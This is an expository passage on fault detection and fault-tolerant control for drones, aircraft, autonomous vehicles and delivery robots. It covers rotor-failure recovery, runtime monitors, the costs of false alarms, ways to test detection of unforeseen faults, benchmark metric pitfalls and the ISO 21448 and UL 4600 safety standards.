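These machines often need control reconfiguration, which changes the controller so that the remaining actuators do the work of the failed one. On a four-rotor drone, each rotor normally carries a quarter of the weight. If one fails, the rotor diagonally opposite must nearly stop too, or the drone will tip over. The other two then each carry half the weight. Because they turn in the same direction, nothing balances their twisting effect, and the drone spins until air resistance limits its speed. The controller stops controlling the drone's heading so that it can still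 control its height and position.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, tested recovery from a rotor failure on a real 1.15 kg drone. While it hovered at 1 m, someone jammed a propeller with a wooden stick. The software compared the motor's actual speed with the commanded speed, identified the failure within 27 milliseconds and reconfigured the controller. The drone fell 0.55 m, so it would have hit the ground if it had been hovering at half the height. It then climbed back to 1 m while spinning almost twice a second.

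In their simulations, how quickly a stopped motor had to be detected depended on what the drone was doing. They compared their detector with a slower one that used the same type of controller, so the difference in detection time probably explains most of the difference in results. When a motor stopped as the drone hovered, both detectors were fast enough in every flight. When it stopped as the drone flew a figure of eight at 2 m/s, the drone recovered in every flight when detection took 0.028 seconds, but in only 70% when it took 0.225 seconds. During take-off, the drone crashed when the slower detector took about 0.19 seconds, but took off safely when the faster one took 0.02 seconds.

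This is strong evidence that reconfiguration can work on a real machine. However, the designers had prepared for the loss of a rotor, and their system does not handle the loss of two. The speed check does help with some unexpected faults, because it works whatever made the motor stop.

Reconfiguration also requires another actuator that can do the same job. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes an aircraft whose rudder sticks. When the residual crosses a threshold, the software updates its model of what each control surface does and uses the healthy surfaces to compensate. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) describes a drone that changes from vertical to winged flight, where only the elevator controls pitch. When the elevator lost half its effect, the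 other actuators could not fully compensate.

An adaptive controller can sometimes cope with a fault without identifying it. In *Fault-tolerant control and fault detection for unmanned aerial vehicles*, Rupp (2005) designed one that adjusts itself until the aircraft behaves like a reference model, even when an actuator is stuck at an unknown angle. This suits unmodelled faults well, but it needs a second actuator that affects the aircraft in a similar way. Rupp tested it in simulation. In *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Lee, Spencer and colleagues (2022) flew an adaptive autopilot on a real aircraft, but with deliberately poor controller settings as the test. They tested a stuck control surface only in simulation.

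### A driving study in which the fallback fell short

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studthe effects of faulty commands in simulated driving. A car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel ran out. The faults made the planner issue commands that could be safe on the road but make the trip fail, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint.

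Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 trips. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did not change this rate, because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. Tsai and Hariri's monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete the trip after each command, and replaced unsuitable commands with a cautious fallback, which raised the success rate to 73%. The improvement is well outside the margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

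On trips without faults, the monitor also wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it looked. At four steps, the setting that Tsai and Hariri prefer, it rejected 8%, the fallback took control an average of 1.5 times per trip, and the car completed 83% of trips. All the success rates on these trips are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each setting was tested on only six trips. The study gives no success rate for fault-free trips without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the false interventions caused any failures.

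Thirty trips with faults still failed under the new monitor. The fallback took over in all 30, but it could only stay in its lane and slow down, and 21 of these failures happened in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in nine of them, so a better detector might have helped with those, but preventing most of the failures would have required a more capable fallback. None of the faults involved a broken part of the car, which would probably have made recovery harder.

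### How false alarms create danger

Each unnecessary response carries some risk. With the lower CUSUM threshold, the delivery robot gives a false alarm about every 2.3 days, or roughly 1,600 times in ten years. Suppose it makes an emergency stop at every alarm, and its brake becomes dangerously worn once in that time, so the alarm prevents one collision. The monitor causes more collisions than it prevents if more than one in 1,600 of the unnecessary stops causes a collision, perhaps because a cyclist is close behind. The higher threshold gives only about four false alarms in ten years, so the monitor would be worthwhile even if the stops were far more dangerous.

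An operator who has inspected a healthy brake after hundreds of false alarms is unlikely to hurry when the next alarm comes, and may switch the monitor off.

Frequent interventions can also damage the machine. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in safety filters, which correct a controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A monitor could therefore help cause the kind of fault it should detect. In a system that switches between controllers, designers can reduce the problem by requiring a minimum time between switches.

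Even a single switch between controllers can be too abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to tiny changes in control, and proposes using a weighted combination of the two controllers' commands. This makes the handover smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a pallet and the other steers right, averaging their commands can steer the vehicle straight into the pallet.

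Bansal and colleagues try to avoid the switch. An earlier version of their system could respond only by stopping the car completely, which could badly reduce performance even when nothing was wrong. In the new version, the safety layer first reports to the main controller which limit its command would break and requests another. The safety layer takes over only if the second command is also unsafe.

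For the delivery robot, the designers could set each threshold according to the consequences of a false alarm. Reaching the lower threshold during a hard stop could trigger the second brake. A false alarm would then only make the robot stop a little sooner than planned, while a true alarm would come in time to prevent the collision at 3 m/s. Reaching the higher threshold could take the robot out of service until a mechanic has inspected it.

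## Measuring how well a monitor catches unforeseen faults

To choose between the delivery robot's two alarm thresholds, its designers need to know what share of faults the monitor catches at each one. To test for a worn brake, they can fit worn pads to a robot, drive it and count the alarms. They can't do this for a fault that nobody has thought of, because a tester has to know what to break. Every detection rate measured this way comes from faults that somebody listed, so applying it to unlisted faults requires an assumption.

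### Fault injection and the ROSACE flight controller

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and recording how the system responds. On a real machine, the tester might jam a propeller with a stick. In a simulation, the tester can overwrite a sensor's reading or change an equation, which is cheaper and doesn't damage the machine.

Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, injected sensor faults into ROSACE, a public model of an airliner's autopilot. The simulated aircraft is cruising at 10,000 m when the autopilot receives a command to climb at 2.5 m/s. The climb rate must rise from 10% to 90% of that target within 6 seconds, exceed it by no more than 10%, and settle to within 5% of it within 10 seconds. With these figures, any response that meets the settling requirement also meets a fourth requirement,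 on the remaining error.

The researchers either added random noise to the readings or made them sink steadily towards zero. They compared the original aircraft, which has one sensor for each quantity, with a version that has three sensors and a voter.

| Sensors and fault | Rises in time | Limits overshoot | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 10 times the normal noise power | Yes | Yes | No |
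| Single, 100 times the normal noise power | Yes | No | No |
| Single, reading sinks slowly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single, reading sinks quickly | No | Yes | No |
| Triple, one with 10 times the normal noise power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triple, one reading sinks slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If exactly two of the three readings agree within a tolerance, the voter averages them and ignores the third. If all three agree, or none do, it averages all three. The voter doesn't need to know why a sensor is wrong, so it should also handle many unlisted faults in a single sensor. The published rule doesn't cover readings that form two agreeing pairs, such as 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6 with a tolerance of 1. Bozzano and colleagues expect the protection to end when two of the three sensors fail, but they do not report verdicts for that case.

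A program called COMPASTA generated the test cases from a formal model of the aircraft and its faults. This guarantees that the tests cover the combinations the researchers specified, which are easy to miss when writing tests by hand. However, the specification contained only two kinds of sensor fault. The results show only whether the aircraft still flew correctly, and don't include detection delay or false alarm rate.

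Fault injection can still reveal unexpected effects of an expected fault. Noise in the airspeed sensor alone stopped the climb rate from settling, although the designers had intended the two control loops to be nearly independent.

### Withholding whole types of fault

The closest substitute for an unforeseen fault is a known fault that the detector wasn't trained on. The tester removes every recording of one fault type from the training data, builds the detector, and checks whether it labels that fault "unknown". *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) distinguishes two errors: mistaking an unknown fault for a known condition, which can lead to wrong decisions, and mistaking a known condition for an unknown fault, which creates extra work for operators.

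*Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) reports results for known and withheld faults in ultrasonic welding, which joins pieces of metal by vibration. Its detector learns the normal range of several features for each known condition and labels a sample "unknown" if it fits none of those conditions. When the researchers withheld the damaged-tool condition, the detector flagged 100% of the samples from it and classified 94% of the known samples correctly.

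A monitor's score on unforeseen faults can depend heavily on which fault the tester withholds from training. *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested one method on a simulated chemical plant. Its ROC-AUC was 100% when the researchers withheld fault 7, 93% for fault 13 and 89% for fault 14. A standard classifier scored 86% for fault 7 but only 57% for fault 14, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

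Unfamiliar data can be easier to detect than ordinary faults. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which concerns a space launcher, the software was evaluated on two test sets. It detected every recording that was unlike its training data, but only 69% and 66% of the faults. The unfamiliar recordings probably stood out more, so detecting all of them is weak evidence that the software would catch subtle new faults.

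Hiding a fault from the designers is also harder than hiding it from the detector. Designers who know which fault they will withhold may choose features that happen to reveal it. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, by Pill, Jung and colleagues, describes a contest that avoids this problem. Competitors receive a simulator of LUMEN, a real rocket engine, with 21 faults they can switch on. The organisers then test each entry on a second simulator with slightly different physical parameters and some faults the competitors have never seen. They use simulation because deliberately causing faults in the real engine could destroy it.

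In *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025) used a real Volvo car engine but set an easier problem. Six teams knew all four fault types, and the organisers withheld only some fault sizes and directions. For example, the training data for one pressure sensor included only faults that made it read too low, while the test data also included faults that made it read too high.

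| Team | False alarms in healthy data | Faulty data detected | Correct fault ranked first, when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Even this modest change caused false alarms, many of which Jung and colleagues attribute to differences in air pressure and temperature between recordings. Fault isolation generally got worse as the faults became less like those in the training data. All six systems could output "unknown", but the test contained no unknown type of fault, so it did not measure how well they would recognise one.

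### What the withheld fault stands for

A withheld-fault test predicts performance on future faults only if those faults resemble the withheld ones, which there is good reason to doubt. A fault is usually on the test's fault list because an engineer thought of it and somebody could reproduce or simulate it. The list is therefore much more likely to include simple defects in single parts than interactions such as the one between the self-driving car Alice's brakes and its tilting laser scanners.

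Some faults produce readings within the normal range. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026), a study of power lines, notes that a detector trained only on normal data cannot catch these, however large the model is. Its remedy is to measure the detection rate for each type of fault and train an extra detector for each type whose rate is below a chosen limit. Reporting separate rates is good practice, because an average can hide a type that the detector always misses. But the extra detectors need examples to train on, so they don't help with a fault that nobody has recorded.

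### When faults are rare

The earlier formula for the share of correct alarms showed that when faults are rare, most alarms are false, even with a very accurate detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy robots. If an operator uses it to check 10,000 delivery robots, 10 of which have a dangerous fault, it will flag about 10 faulty robots and 100 healthy ones, so only 9% of its alarms will be correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of faulty and healthy robots, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

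A second check on every flagged robot could reduce the 100 false alarms to 1 while keeping nearly all the true alarms, but only if the two checks make independent errors. They may not, because a heavy parcel could make a robot with a healthy brake fail both checks.

Nobody knows how many robots have an unforeseen fault, so the operator can't calculate in advance what share of alarms will be correct. But the operator can measure the false alarm rate on healthy robots and plan for the work it creates. In this example, false alarms cause about 100 unnecessary inspections per round, whether ten robots are faulty or none.

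### A clean record in a small test

Suppose a detector misses a share p of faults. The probability that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
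| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector misses one fault, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

The first row fits Khushivant's likelihood ratio test, which detected the chipped propeller blade on all 12 damaged flights. Even if those flights were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%. The test also raised a false alarm on one of six healthy flights, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 0.4% to 64%. Each flight supplied many overlapping windows of data, so counting every window as a separate trial would greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

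The bound also applies only to faults like those in the trials. In Khushivant's data, the ROC-AUC for single windows fell from 92% when the blade had lost 10% to 80% when it had lost 5%, so damage size alone made a clear difference. For the delivery robot, 300 successful tests with the brake at 70% would put the miss rate for that fault below about 1% but would provide no evidence about a slipping parking lock.

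For unforeseen faults, each fault type counts as one trial, regardless of how many recordings it has. A detector that flags every recording of one withheld type has passed one trial, and the upper bound on the share of types it misses is 95%. If a team withheld each of LUMEN's 21 faults in turn and the detector caught them all, the bound would be 13%. Even that figure assumes that future faults are a random sample from the same source as those 21, which they probably are not.

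### Full credit for one hit

Some benchmarks also inflate scores in how they count hits. An anomaly in a recording usually lasts for many time steps. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one of those steps gets credit for all of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reasoning that a single alarm lets an operator examine the data and find the rest of the anomaly. That is reasonable for recall, but the rule also counts the extra steps as correct alarms in the precision score.

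Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including one anomaly that lasts 500 steps, and a useless detector raises alarms at random on 1% of steps. On average, it flags 5 anomalous steps and 95 normal ones, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. The chance that it hits the anomaly at least once is 99.3%. Point adjustment then turns the 5 correct steps into 500, and the score becomes

2 × 500 / (500 + 95 + 500) ≈ 0.91

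Calculating precision before the adjustment would reduce this to about 0.1. *Navigating the Metric Maze* notes that doing so would avoid the problem, but recommends the composite F-score instead when one warning during an anomaly is enough.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites earlier work in which random scores beat the leading detectors on most benchmark datasets after point adjustment but did worst without it.

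Point adjustment also ignores delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which a detector gets perfect recall on a seven-step anomaly whether it flags the first three steps or the last three. The delivery robot's slower CUSUM test, whose alarm came just after the collision, could also get full credit. Some researchers count only alarms within a fixed number of steps of the anomaly's start. That limit should be based on how much time the controller needs to respond.

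Newer scores are harder to inflate, but some remain vulnerable if researchers try many detectors and report the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this with random detectors on six benchmarks. A single random detector rarely came close to the best real one, but the best of three reached 90% of its score on a quarter of the recordings under affiliation-F1. Under ROC-based measures, this took about ten attempts. Random detectors' scores on measures based on precision and recall stayed low on all but one benchmark, so these measures are a safer choice when anomalies are rare.

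### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Two safety standards for autonomous vehicles address hazards that nobody has listed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers dangers caused by gaps in a vehicle's specification or by systems that perform too poorly for the situation. Alice's tilting scanners are an example. According to ISO's contents list, the standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, and under the second, manufacturers evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios they have not identified. Other clauses cover deciding whether to release the vehicle and watching for problems once it is in use.

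ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, a separate series on malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A wheel sensor that starts to miss pulses would therefore come under ISO 26262, even if nobody had foreseen that fault. The "unknown" in ISO 21448 is mainly an unfamiliar situation, such as an unusual road layout, rather than an unfamiliar fault. The 2022 edition is still current. ISO began studying a working draft of its replacement on 3 July 2026, and the draft's scope has the same exclusion.

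UL 4600 requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. The current edition, the third, dates from March 2023. According to its scope statement, in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to its lists of topics. The committee in charge planned to discuss an example safety case in April 2026, according to the US consumer safety regulator's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (CPSC, 2026).

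UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to keep checking the safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. For the claim that the delivery robots' brakes deliver at least 90% of the commanded deceleration, an indicator might be the average percentage delivered over each robot's last 100 stops. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that some indicators, such as a count of accidents, register harm after it happens. Others, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can give a warning beforehand. The standard does not allow manufacturers to rely only on indicators that register harm afterward.

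### Reports from the field

Field data can include faults that no tester thought of, so it is the most direct evidence about them. It also helps other machines of the same type, as it did when the second Qantas crew used instructions written after the first accident. But somebody has to notice the first case. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and that a response may come too late to prevent harm. They propose a further check for accidents that occur without any warning from the lower-level indicators, which would expose a gap in the monitoring, but only after the accident.

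A missed fault often leaves no record, because the operator counts a robot as healthy if its monitor raises no alarm and nothing bad happens. To estimate how many faults the monitors miss, the operator needs to inspect a random sample of robots whose monitors have not raised an alarm.

Suppose mechanics follow up alarms in a fleet of 10,000 robots and find 100 robots with real faults. They then inspect 300 of the other 9,900 and find no faults. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the 9,900, or about 99 robots, could still be faulty, so the monitor might have caught only half the faults. If the mechanics inspected 3,000 and again found no faults, the limit would fall to about 10 robots, and the monitor would have caught at least 90% of the faults.

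These inspections can reveal faults that nobody had listed in advance, which neither fault injection nor a withheld-fault test can do. But they are expensive and depend on the mechanics recognising the defect. A particle strike that changes a value in memory, for example, may leave nothing for them to find.
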